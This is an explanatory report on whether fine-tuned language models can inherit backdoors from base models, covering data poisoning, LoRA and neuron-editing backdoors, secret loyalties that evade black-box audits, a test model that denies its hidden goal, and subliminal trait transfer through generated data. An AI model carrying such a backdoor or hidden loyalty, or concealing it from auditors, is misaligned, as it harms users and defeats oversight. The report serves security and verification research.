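# Verifying that fine-tuned models do not inherit backdoors from their base model

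## Base models, fine-tuning and backdoors

Few organisations that run their own language model trained it from scratch. Most take a base model, a trained model that somebody else has published, and fine-tune it by training it a little further on their own material. The fine-tuned model owes most of its abilities to training that its owner neither ran nor saw, and it could also inherit a backdoor from the base model. In AI security, a backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a model and that appears only when a certain input or condition, the trigger, is present. Whether anyone can verify that a fine-tuned model has not inherited one is a question for both machine learning and software supply-chain security, which studies how people can rely on components that strangers built.

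### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. The procedure takes in text as a sequence of short pieces, called tokens, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, repeating this until it has produced an answer, a program or a command.

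A model's weights come from training rather than being chosen by hand. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and feeds in a huge body of text, much of it from the public web. After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the true next token more probable. A common rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens of text per weight, or 260 billion tokens for a 13-billion-weight model, which is small by present standards. The developer then uses shorter rounds of post-training to teach the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and use tools.

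Fine-tuning fits a finished model to a task by giving it more of the same kind of training on far less data, often a few thousand examples. A bank might download a general model and fine-tune it into a coding assistant for its programmers. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Another method uses fewer computing resources by freezing the base model and training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works on top of it. The most common adapter method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a frozen table of weights *W*, LoRA trains two narrow tables, *B* and *A*, and the model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of width 8 needs 65,536.

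Either way, the bank starts from a file of numbers whose history it has to take on trust. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that an engineer can work out what a training script or a configuration file does from its contents, but cannot work out a trained model's behaviour by inspection alone. The bank can run the model on test questions, but the answers show only how it behaves on those questions.

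### What the fine-tuner can see

Developers vary widely in how much of the earlier training they disclose. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of openness that people often confuse. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it and change it. With open data, the developer also publishes the training data from every stage, or at least identifies the sources precisely enough for others to rebuild most of the collection. An open pipeline adds documentation and the code for preparing the data, training the model and evaluating it.

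Most well-known downloadable models, including Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Google's Gemma 4, are open only in their weights. A smaller group is open in all three respects, including OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5. Customers can use closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 family, only through the company's servers. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model this way, but those customers do not see the weights.

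How open a fine-tuned model is depends partly on its base model. BgGPT, a Bulgarian model, was built by continuing to train Google's Gemma 2. The third version of Singapore's SEA-LION builds on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and Zingg and colleagues class it as closed in data and pipeline, although they count the first SEA-LION among the open-data models. The clearest case is Jupiter-N-120B, which the British company Locai Labs post-trained from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Locai has released all of its own post-training data, but Nvidia has released only part of Nemotron's pretraining data, so someone who read every example Locai published would still not have seen all the data that shaped the model.

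### A backdoor in a coding assistant

Suppose the bank's assistant writes sound code unless the name Heron, a fictional payments library, appears in a request or a file path. When it does, the assistant leaves out the check that stops outsiders from running their own commands on a database. Security researchers call the name the trigger and the missing check the payload. If the bank's testers never use the name, they will see only sound code.

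An attacker could create this behaviour by poisoning the training data, which means adding documents in which code for Heron always lacks the check. The model then learns this pattern as it learns any other in the text. Somebody with access to the weights could also create the behaviour by altering them directly. Neither method puts malicious code into the model file, so a virus scanner would not detect the backdoor.

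The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoor behaviour appears. If 200 requests mention Heron and 180 of the answers lack the check, the rate is 90%. An attacker also cares about false alarms, since a backdoor that goes off at random will attract attention. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, put both quantities into symbols. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output on an input *x*, let *τ*(*x*) be the same input with the trigger added, and let *π*(*y*) be the attacker's version of the proper output *y*. Then

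attack success rate = Pr[ *f*(*τ*(*x*)) = *π*(*y*) ]

false-trigger rate = Pr[ *f*(*x*) = *π*(*y*) ]

and the attacker wants a value near 1 on the upper line and near 0 on the lower one, with the model's ordinary work no worse than before.

Published backdoor success rates are not always comparable, because researchers count successes differently. Some sample one answer per prompt. Others sample many and count the prompt as a success if the payload appears even once, which gives a much higher rate for the same model. One argument for the second method is that an attacker may need only one success among thousands of users.

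### Who could plant one

Zingg and colleagues describe four adversaries, and what each of them can reach decides whether a base model is at risk.

The inference-time adversary controls only the model's inputs, either as a user or as the author of text the model will read, such as a web page with hidden instructions. They can prompt the model into misbehaving or trigger a backdoor that someone else planted, but they cannot put one into the weights.

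An external model poisoner has no access to the developer's systems but can publish poisoned text on sites from which developers collect training data, without knowing when or whether anyone will collect it. The poisoner can also alter a published model's weights and offer the altered model under the original name. Comparing the file's fingerprint with the original's exposes this swap, but it does not detect poisoned text, which reached the model before the developer computed the fingerprint.

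A malicious insider works for the developer and has access to data, training code or weights, but must get past code review, data audits and pre-release tests. A malicious developer does not face these checks, because the organisation itself is the adversary and controls the data, the pipeline and the final weights. It aims to produce a model that passes outside audits but still works against its users.

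So everyone on the list except the run-time user can plant a backdoor in a base model. The developer's good character gives the bank less assurance than it might seem to, because an honest developer can publish a poisoned model without knowing it. Zingg and colleagues note that if a backdoor does come to light, it is hard to prove that the developer put it there, since somebody else may have poisoned the data first. An honest developer whose data an outsider has poisoned can help the bank investigate, whereas every record that a dishonest developer provides is suspect.

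### How little it takes

Researchers long assumed that a poisoner would need to control some fixed share of the training data. A typical figure was 0.1%, which for a model trained on 260 billion tokens means 260 million tokens of planted text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, a behavior that is harmless and easy to measure.

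The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. The same pattern held when the team poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B so that the trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

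A backdoor that produces gibberish is very different from Heron, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would last through realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both points in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built command-line agents, which are programs that run a model's output as commands on the user's machine, and poisoned only the pretraining data. The payload was a command that downloads and runs whatever script the attacker has put online. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, still issued that command after clean post-training for 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger, an ordinary-looking folder name. This is a generous count, because a prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 tries produced the command. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the success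 rate was 10.5%. The attack also used far more text than 250 documents, but the success rate stayed above zero down to a poisoning rate of 0.0005%. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, that is about half a million tokens, close to the amount in the gibberish experiment.

An attacker who starts from a finished model has an easier job. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes a one-person demonstration for the security company AISLE that added a single LoRA adapter to each of five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The backdoor was triggered when the model recognised that a file belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, rather than by a fixed word. The model would then repair the security flaw as asked and add one inert line that prints the word "Hacked".

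On 941 test prompts, all five models added the line in every kernel fix and nowhere else, and the repairs were correct. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model and cost about $30 in computing. The perfect scores are slightly less impressive than they look, because the kernel prompts meant to be new to the models came from only four files, and because always adding the same line is easier to learn than writing a subtle flaw to suit each program. AISLE also sells protection against such attacks. But the experiment's main point does not depend on a subtle flaw. Anyone who uploads a fine-tuned model or an adapter to a public site could have done the same, and the next user may take that upload as a base.

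Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft came to a similar view in November 2026, warning in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Syros and colleagues, a group that shares three members with that team, tested the attack on two open-weight models in three agent programs and reached success rates of up to 96.2%. This took more work than backdooring a chat model because poisoned fine-tuning alone made the models worse at coding. The researchers had to repair the damage with another round of training, which left the backdoor in place. Some of the finished models scored higher on standard coding tests than the clean originals, which would give a developer choosing a base model a reason to pick the poisoned one.

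An attacker can plant a backdoor without using training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons, the small calculating units inside a model, can make a capable agent carry out an attacker's command when a trigger occurs. The trigger can be as simple as the date reaching 2027, according to Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (2026).

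### Whether it has happened

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly reported a learned backdoor in a widely used base model. Microsoft had not seen its neuron-editing method used outside the laboratory, according to Kobie.

The incidents cited in discussions of inherited backdoors are of other kinds. In February 2024 researchers disclosed that about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, would run malicious code on any computer that loaded them. Cesarano and Monperrus rightly count this as a failure of the AI supply chain, but the harm came from ordinary program code packed into the files, not from anything the models had learned. Mada writes that trojan models have already appeared in the wild and gives PoisonGPT as the example, but PoisonGPT was a demonstration in which a model on a public site looked like the genuine one and stated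 falsehoods.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none, because a company that downloads a poisoned model and tests it in the usual way may find nothing wrong. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model, and they never issued the attacker's command on ordinary command-line tasks.

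## What it means to verify that nothing was inherited

A supplier who tells the bank that a base model has been "verified" could mean any of three things. The identity claim is that the bank's file contains the weights the developer published. The process claim is that those weights came from the data and code the developer declared. The behaviour claim is that no input triggers a hidden behaviour. The bank cares mainly about the behaviour claim, which doesn't follow from either of the others.

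### Identity, process and behaviour

Identity is the easiest to check. The bank compares the hash, or fingerprint, of its file with the one the developer published. Changing even one bit of the file would change its hash. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends such checks to detect swapped models.

Comparing hashes is less useful for descendants of the base model. Unless the fine-tuning sits in a separate adapter, the new weights differ from the base model's, and so do the hashes. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. A hash can confirm that such a model differs from the original, but not whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

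The identity claim can also be true while the process claim is false. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a neuron-editing method from Microsoft that needs no retraining. A dishonest developer could run the declared training, edit the resulting weights and publish the hash of the edited file. Every download would match that hash, even though the declared data and code would not have produced those weights.

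Banerjee and Aarne consider direct tampering with weights a lesser threat because it leaves traces. But their examples are crude (setting weights to zero, adding random noise). The noise shows up as a jump in error against the developer's saved checkpoints, which the bank does not have, and a dishonest developer would not report the jump. Zingg and colleagues conclude that outsiders currently have no practical way to check that a model's published weights came from its published data and code.

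Suppose a third party repeated the training and got the same weights bit for bit. If 250 of the training documents were poisoned, the repeat would reproduce the backdoor. The claims about the model's identity and training process would hold, but the claim about its behaviour would not. Anyone could read the poisoned documents, but Zingg and colleagues judge the training data of leading models too large to inspect in the necessary depth, even with automated tools.

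### The behaviour claim in symbols

With *f*(*x*) again standing for the model's output on an input *x*, let *X* be the set of inputs that the claim covers and *B* the set of outputs that count as the hidden behaviour. The claim is then

for every *x* in *X*: *f*(*x*) is not in *B*

Since software usually picks a model's tokens partly at random, a more careful version allows a small chance *ε* of failure on each input:

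for every *x* in *X*: Pr[ *f*(*x*) is in *B* ] ≤ *ε*

The words "for every" make the claim hard to verify. A single bad output refutes the strict version, but tests could prove it only by covering all of *X*, because a clean output supports it only for the input that produced it. If the bank knew about Heron, it could restrict *X* to requests that mention Heron, try a few hundred and get a useful answer. Because the bank knows neither the trigger nor the payload, *X* has to include everything the assistant might receive, and the claim has to hold for every *B* an attacker might have wanted.

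### What a million clean tests show

Suppose the model misbehaves on a share *p* of the inputs from which the testers draw at random. The chance that *N* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, then, *N* clean tests rule out a failure rate above about 3/*N*. A million clean tests put the limit at 3 in a million. If the bank's programmers send 10 million requests a year, that still leaves room for 30 bad answers.

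The limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Suppose Heron appears in one ordinary request in 10 million and triggers the backdoor 90% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 9 in 100 million, far below the limit. A million random tests would have only about a 9% chance of triggering the backdoor even once, but an attacker who can get the name into one of the bank's files can trigger it deliberately.

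A trigger can also be much rarer than a name. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10^50 sequences, and the attacker picks one. A billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^26 of them. A one-word trigger like Heron is easier to find, since a tester could try every word in a dictionary. But the attacker can make this harder by requiring two conditions at once. Banerjee and Aarne describe a coding backdoor that requires both signs of an American codebase and a particular company's name. If each condition holds independently in one test prompt in a thousand, both hold in one in a million.

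Testers can also try to provoke the behaviour instead of drawing prompts at random. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on five altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, each with a clean counterpart. Each altered version had a bad habit, such as failing to mention obvious dangers, that appeared when the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) indicated that nobody would review the answers. The team tried ten known attacks on all ten models. Half the attacks involved writing the opening words of the model's answer, and half involved asking it to play another character. The habits appeared at indistinguishable rates in the altered and clean models. Better tools would not make it possible to verify in general that nothing was inherited, since researchers have proved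 that some backdoors cannot be found even with full access to the weights.

### Biases, bugs and jailbreaks

Tests work much better against a uniform bias, which appears whether or not a trigger is present. Banerjee and Aarne consider ideological slant the least worrying kind of tampering because an evaluator can uncover it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. If a slant shows in 5% of answers on some topic, 60 random questions on that topic have about a 95% chance of revealing it. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that it is harder to agree on what a neutral answer would be.

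An ordinary bug can produce the same code as a backdoor. The bank's assistant might sometimes leave out the database check for any library, because programmers often left it out of the public code the model trained on. In the Heron case, the omission depends on the name, and somebody arranged it that way. A tester may be able to observe that the omission depends on the name, but cannot observe that somebody arranged it.

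A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The person typing it wants the harmful output and exploits a weakness that need not have been planted. By contrast, a programmer can activate a backdoor unknowingly by opening a file that contains its trigger. Removing poisoned data does not prevent jailbreaks, because a model trained on harmless data can still produce unsafe outputs.

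One reported case has features of both a jailbreak and a backdoor. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and in 2025 this let users get past the model's safety rules. The effect is the same as a jailbreak, but if the text did work through the training data, somebody planted the weakness in advance, which makes it a backdoor. It would then be an exception to the general lack of reported backdoors in widely used models, though it helps users break the rules rather than attacking them.

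### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a model with a secret loyalty as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from the research group Forethought, summarises two ways in which loyalties vary. Activation can depend on a narrow trigger or on the model's own continuous assessment of the situation, and the resulting action can be fixed in advance or chosen by the model to suit the situation. Heron has a narrow trigger and an action fixed in advance. When activation depends on the model's own assessment, there is no fixed trigger to find.

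Many cases fall between a backdoor with a trigger and a loyalty. One test model in *Telling FIBS* (2026) steers questions about renting processors towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. It denies having this goal when asked, and it behaves like the original model with free users. The customer's status is the trigger, and the behaviour it triggers is loyalty to Bird Labs.

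In mid-2026 Banerjee and Aarne judged that existing models lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for a principal across many situations, but thought models might soon have both. Kwon and colleagues see one advantage for defenders in the fact that a loyalty has to favour somebody. Testers can list likely principals and check whether a model treats any of them differently from comparable people or organisations.

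### The narrow-loyalty experiments

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built what they describe as the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They trained LoRA adapters on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights). Each model was meant to be secretly loyal to a politician whom the paper does not name. If a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician when acted on, the model was meant to encourage violence, sabotage or other extreme acts. Otherwise, it was meant to act as a normal assistant.

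The training set contained 60,237 artificial conversations of three types. In the first, the user was an extremist who favoured a particular politician, and the model encouraged them. In the other two, the user either favoured that politician but was not an extremist, or was an extremist who favoured a different politician, and the model refused. Training also penalised departures from the original model's answers in ordinary chats.

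The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations designed to bring it out, at all three model sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user was not an extremist and in at most 1% of those about another politician. Without training on refusals in these two kinds of conversation, a 7-billion-weight model showed the loyalty in 22% and 19% of them, respectively.

The researchers then audited the models using only inputs and outputs. They used five techniques, including asking direct questions and supplying the start of an answer, and varied how much the auditor knew across five levels. At the three lowest levels, every technique failed on every model, even when the auditor knew which kind of user would activate the loyalty. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the best combination of technique and model had a 17% success rate.

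Each of those zeros comes from 30 answers. By the 3/*N* rule, that rules out a success rate above about 10% but not one of 5%, and the true upper limit is higher because the 30 answers came from ten prompts used three times each. Petri, an automated auditing program that holds whole conversations with a model, did no better at the three lowest levels. With both the politician and the activation condition disclosed, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the untrained 1.5-billion-weight model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations, so an auditor without a clean model for comparison could easily have flagged the wrong model.

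The low detection rates partly reflect how narrow the loyalty was. In another experiment, the researchers diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, down to 3.125% of the training data. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of conversations similar to the training examples, but in at most 3% of Petri's conversations. An audit is unlikely to find a behaviour that does not occur during it, but a loyalty that depends this much on a conversation's style would also be less useful to an attacker. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better training data could make the loyalty more reliable.

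Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor for comparison, using a fixed sentence about a sunset to make the 7-billion-weight model declare its love for the politician. This backdoor worked every time after 896 examples, while the loyalty needed the full training set to reach about 70%. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the loyal behaviour, though its trigger condition was also more complex. If loyalties generally need far more poisoned data, inspecting the training data becomes a more promising defence. The researchers had another model rate 100 random training conversations for how worrying they were. With 12.5% of the data poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned, and with 3.125% poisoned, one of three was. These counts are very small, and a bank that downloads only the weights has no training data to inspect.

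In principle, an auditor could test every plausible principal with every plausible activation condition. With 100 of each and 20 conversations per pair, this would take 200,000 conversations for one model. Entrants in a public detection challenge start with even less information. For one of its models, *sl-organism-c-7b*, they have to determine whether the model has a loyalty at all, which is closer to the bank's position than auditing a model known to have one.

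### Hard cases for the definition

One hard case is a trigger that depends on the date, such as the arrival of 2027 in Microsoft's example. A language model usually gets the date from text, such as the system prompt or a tool's output, so the date is part of *x* and the definition still works. But tests may miss the trigger. Tests that use the real date in December 2026 include no inputs from 2027, so their 3/*N* limit does not cover January 2027. Testers can write later dates into the prompts, but they would also have to think of everything else that changes with time, such as a library's version number.

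A behaviour spread over many harmless acts does not fit the simple formula, because no single output belongs in *B*. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, one of which is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Any one answer might be defensible, so *B* has to describe a pattern across many answers, and the tester needs a baseline to compare them with.

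Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model that plants security flaws in its code at a rate within the normal range for AI-written software. Suppose 5% of ordinary answers contain a flaw, and the trigger raises this to 8%. A tester would need about 1,000 answers with the trigger and 1,000 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The tester would also have to suspect the right trigger already.

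Sheshadri and colleagues also measured how well an AI agent could audit their models. The agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. These figures cover all 14 behaviours, including some that the models displayed quite openly. The agent also knew that each model had a hidden behaviour and could submit ten guesses.

The remaining difficulty is a hidden flaw that nobody intended. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. Kane and colleagues saw no sign of this on their own test prompts, and only a large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that triggered it. When Kane and colleagues trained a random 5% of an adapter's weights on blatant examples of the behaviour, it reached 64% of the level seen after training the whole adapter. Two behaviours that the search had not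 found, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, stayed at zero. The tendency to falsely claim to have run code was apparently already in the model, although there is no sign that anyone put it there.

In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. The behavior resembled loyalty to the company's owner, but xAI said it was unintended.

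Neither flaw is a backdoor unless somebody planted it, but either would make the behaviour claim false if *B* included it. The claim the bank needs should therefore not depend on intention. Examining the weights can show that a model tends to do something, but not why. Determining whether a flaw was deliberate requires evidence about the people who chose the data and trained the model.

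## What counts as a descendant: inheritance through weights and through generated data

To find out who could have planted a flaw in its assistant, the bank needs to know which earlier models went into it. A model is a descendant of a base model if its weights were computed using the base's weights or outputs that the base generated. Descendants of a descendant also count, so a fine-tuned copy of a fine-tuned copy still descends from the original. A model can also have several parents. DeepSeek used reasoning text from its R1 model to train smaller Qwen and Llama models (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova et al., *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, 2026). Those models descend from Qwen or Llama through weights and from R1 through data.

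Descent gives a backdoor a way in. Whether one comes through depends heavily on the route.

### Descent through weights

Full fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights *W*₀ and ends at *W*₀ + *ΔW*. It may change every weight, but nothing in the procedure resets the parts of the model that the new task does not use.

A LoRA adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged, and disabling it restores the base model exactly. Any backdoor in the base model therefore remains in those weights, and the adapter can at most counteract it.

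Merging combines the weights of two or more finished models, in the simplest case by averaging them. If both parents are fine-tuned copies of the same base, the average is

½(*W*₀ + *ΔW*₁) + ½(*W*₀ + *ΔW*₂) = *W*₀ + ½*ΔW*₁ + ½*ΔW*₂

Averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base keeps the base's contribution in full and halves each fine-tuner's own changes. This weakens a change that only one parent has, but halving a change to the weights need not halve an attack's success rate.

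Developers also build new models from parts of existing ones. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) traced each layer of Llama 3.2-3B to the layer of the larger Llama 3.1-8B that supplied its starting weights. It also identified layers that StripedHyena-7B, a model with a different architecture, shares with Mistral-7B. Such a descendant has only some of its parent's parts, and a backdoor might depend on the parts that were kept or on those that were left out.

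### Descent through generated data

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, without copying any weights. The student may train only on text that the teacher generated, or it may train on the probabilities that the teacher assigned to possible next tokens. These probabilities hold much more information because they also show how likely the teacher was to generate other tokens.

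If some of the prompts mention Heron, a backdoored teacher will answer them with code that lacks the database check, and the student will learn the backdoor from those answers as it would from any poisoned data. A careful reader could in principle spot the bad code, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that traits can also pass through data in which a reader sees no sign of them.

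Researchers gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the "teacher", a system prompt saying that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that broke a strict numbers-only format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on the rest. The student then named owls far more often when asked about its favourite animal. In the version of the study published in *Nature* in April 2026, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). This control is needed because training on thousands of number lists might by itself change how a model talks about animals.

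The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems. A teacher with harmful tendencies passed them on through numbers, even after the researchers removed 666 and other numbers with bad associations.

Cloud and colleagues checked the filtered numbers for hints of owls, by hand and with other language models, and found none they could rely on. Changing the student gave better evidence that the filter hadn't missed any. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher shifted a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which should also have been able to learn the preference if the numbers contained a hint of owls. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

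### The theorem and its main premise

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, perpendicular to that direction. The proof is easiest to follow when the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

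Let *θ*₀ be the shared starting weights. The teacher acquires its trait by a small step of size *h* in a direction *d*, so its weights become *θ*₀ + *hd*. Let *J* be the table of how much each output on some input *x* changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs on *x* then differ from the student's by about *hJd*. To reduce that difference, the student takes a step

*Δθ* ≈ *khJ*ᵀ*Jd*

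where *k* is its learning rate. The inner product of this step with the teacher's direction is

*Δθ* · *d* ≈ *kh*‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. This holds whether *x* is a question about owls, a list of numbers, or noise. The square is zero only if the teacher's step left its outputs on *x* unchanged.

The argument depends on the two models starting from the same weights. The same *J* then appears on both sides, which gives the square *J*ᵀ*J*. A student that starts from different weights has its own table *J*′, and *J*′ᵀ*J* can point in any direction. The gap between the two models' outputs would also reflect all their other differences, and the trait would account for only a tiny part of it.

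The theorem does not fully explain the experimental results. It covers a single step and doesn't quantify how far the student moves, whereas real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps. In addition, the owl-loving teacher got its trait from a prompt, so its weights had not changed and *d* is zero. A rival explanation by Blank and colleagues fits that case better. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes their explanation as saying that the owl prompt acts roughly like a fixed shift in the model's internal activations, which the student learns to reproduce through its weights.

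### How fragile the effect is

Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to what they call divergence tokens, where teachers with different biases would write different next tokens. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) reports that these make up around 5% of tokens. Training on them alone preserves the transfer and leaving them out weakens it, according to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026). A developer who controls the teacher could use this finding to clean a dataset, but someone who buys the finished dataset cannot easily identify these tokens.

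In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded that the transfer was a side effect of LoRA, because it vanished under full fine-tuning and was strongest with adapters of middling rank (width). Feng and colleagues showed that these results depended partly on the training settings. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest-rank adapters transferred the most. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, the student named cats 87% of the time with a rank-1 adapter and 3% with full fine-tuning. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Whether a dataset is harmful can therefore depend on how the buyer fine-tunes on it.

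Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's standard system prompt in place. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt but in only 12.9% without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. The system prompt worked like a trigger even though nobody had planted one, so a test that omits the prompt could miss the inherited preference.

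### Transfer between unrelated models

Brockers and colleagues challenged the shared-weights premise using small networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained a teacher on the digits, then trained a student only to match some extra, meaningless outputs of the teacher on images of random noise. The student still became able to read digits, even when the researchers randomised its hidden layers or gave it a different architecture, provided it had enough extra outputs to match. But the two networks' final layers, which turn internal activity into outputs, had to be compatible. With a random final layer for the digit classes, the student's accuracy fell to chance.

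The theorem holds when the starting weights match, but the effect can also occur when they don't, at least in a toy setting. This result does not imply that a GPT model will influence a Qwen model, since models from different families do not normally share a final layer.

In language models, the number-list effect crosses model families only weakly. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. This large gap gives some support to using an unrelated model to check a suspect one.

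Biases pass between model families more easily through ordinary text. In the phantom transfer experiment, Draganov and colleagues had a biased teacher answer everyday instructions and used a filter to remove answers that hinted at the bias. The bias still reached other model families, partly because the filter missed some hints. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" or "reverence" in about one in 200 rows of the data for a pro-Catholic teacher. A stronger filter rejected about half of the sampled rows with such words, and students trained on new data that passed this filter named Catholicism about half as often at the lowest rank.

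Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, did without a teacher's text altogether. They started from existing preference data, in which each prompt *p* comes with a better response *r*⁺ and a worse one *r*⁻. Using a model with a system prompt *s*, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, they gave each example the score

[log Pr(*r*⁺ | *s*, *p*) − log Pr(*r*⁻ | *s*, *p*)] − [log Pr(*r*⁺ | *p*) − log Pr(*r*⁻ | *p*)]

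The score measures how much the instruction strengthens the model's preference for the better response. A student trained on only the top-scoring examples, without the instruction, answered in Spanish even though none of those examples were in Spanish.

Their explanation treats the log-probability of a response as approximately an inner product of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the prompt and response together:

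log Pr(*r* | *s*, *p*) ≈ ⟨*ψ*(*p*, *r*), *φ*(*s*)⟩

Almost any example leans slightly towards or away from Spanish. Each lean is too small to notice, but thousands in the same direction add up. Syla and Li (2026) explain in lecture notes that transfer between models also assumes that *ψ* is roughly the same in all of them. There is some evidence for this. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports training five models on examples that one of them had selected. The targeted traits grew stronger than they did after training on randomly selected examples, even though four of the five models were unrelated to the one that selected the examples.

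The selecting model contributed neither weights nor text, so the student is not its descendant, but the student still picked up a behaviour from it. A full account of a model's origins would therefore also have to list the models that filtered or ranked its training data.

### Preferences and triggered behaviours

To inherit a backdoor, a student model has to learn both a behaviour and the condition that triggers it. There is less evidence that this happens than that students inherit general preferences, such as a love of owls, which can show in any conversation about animals.

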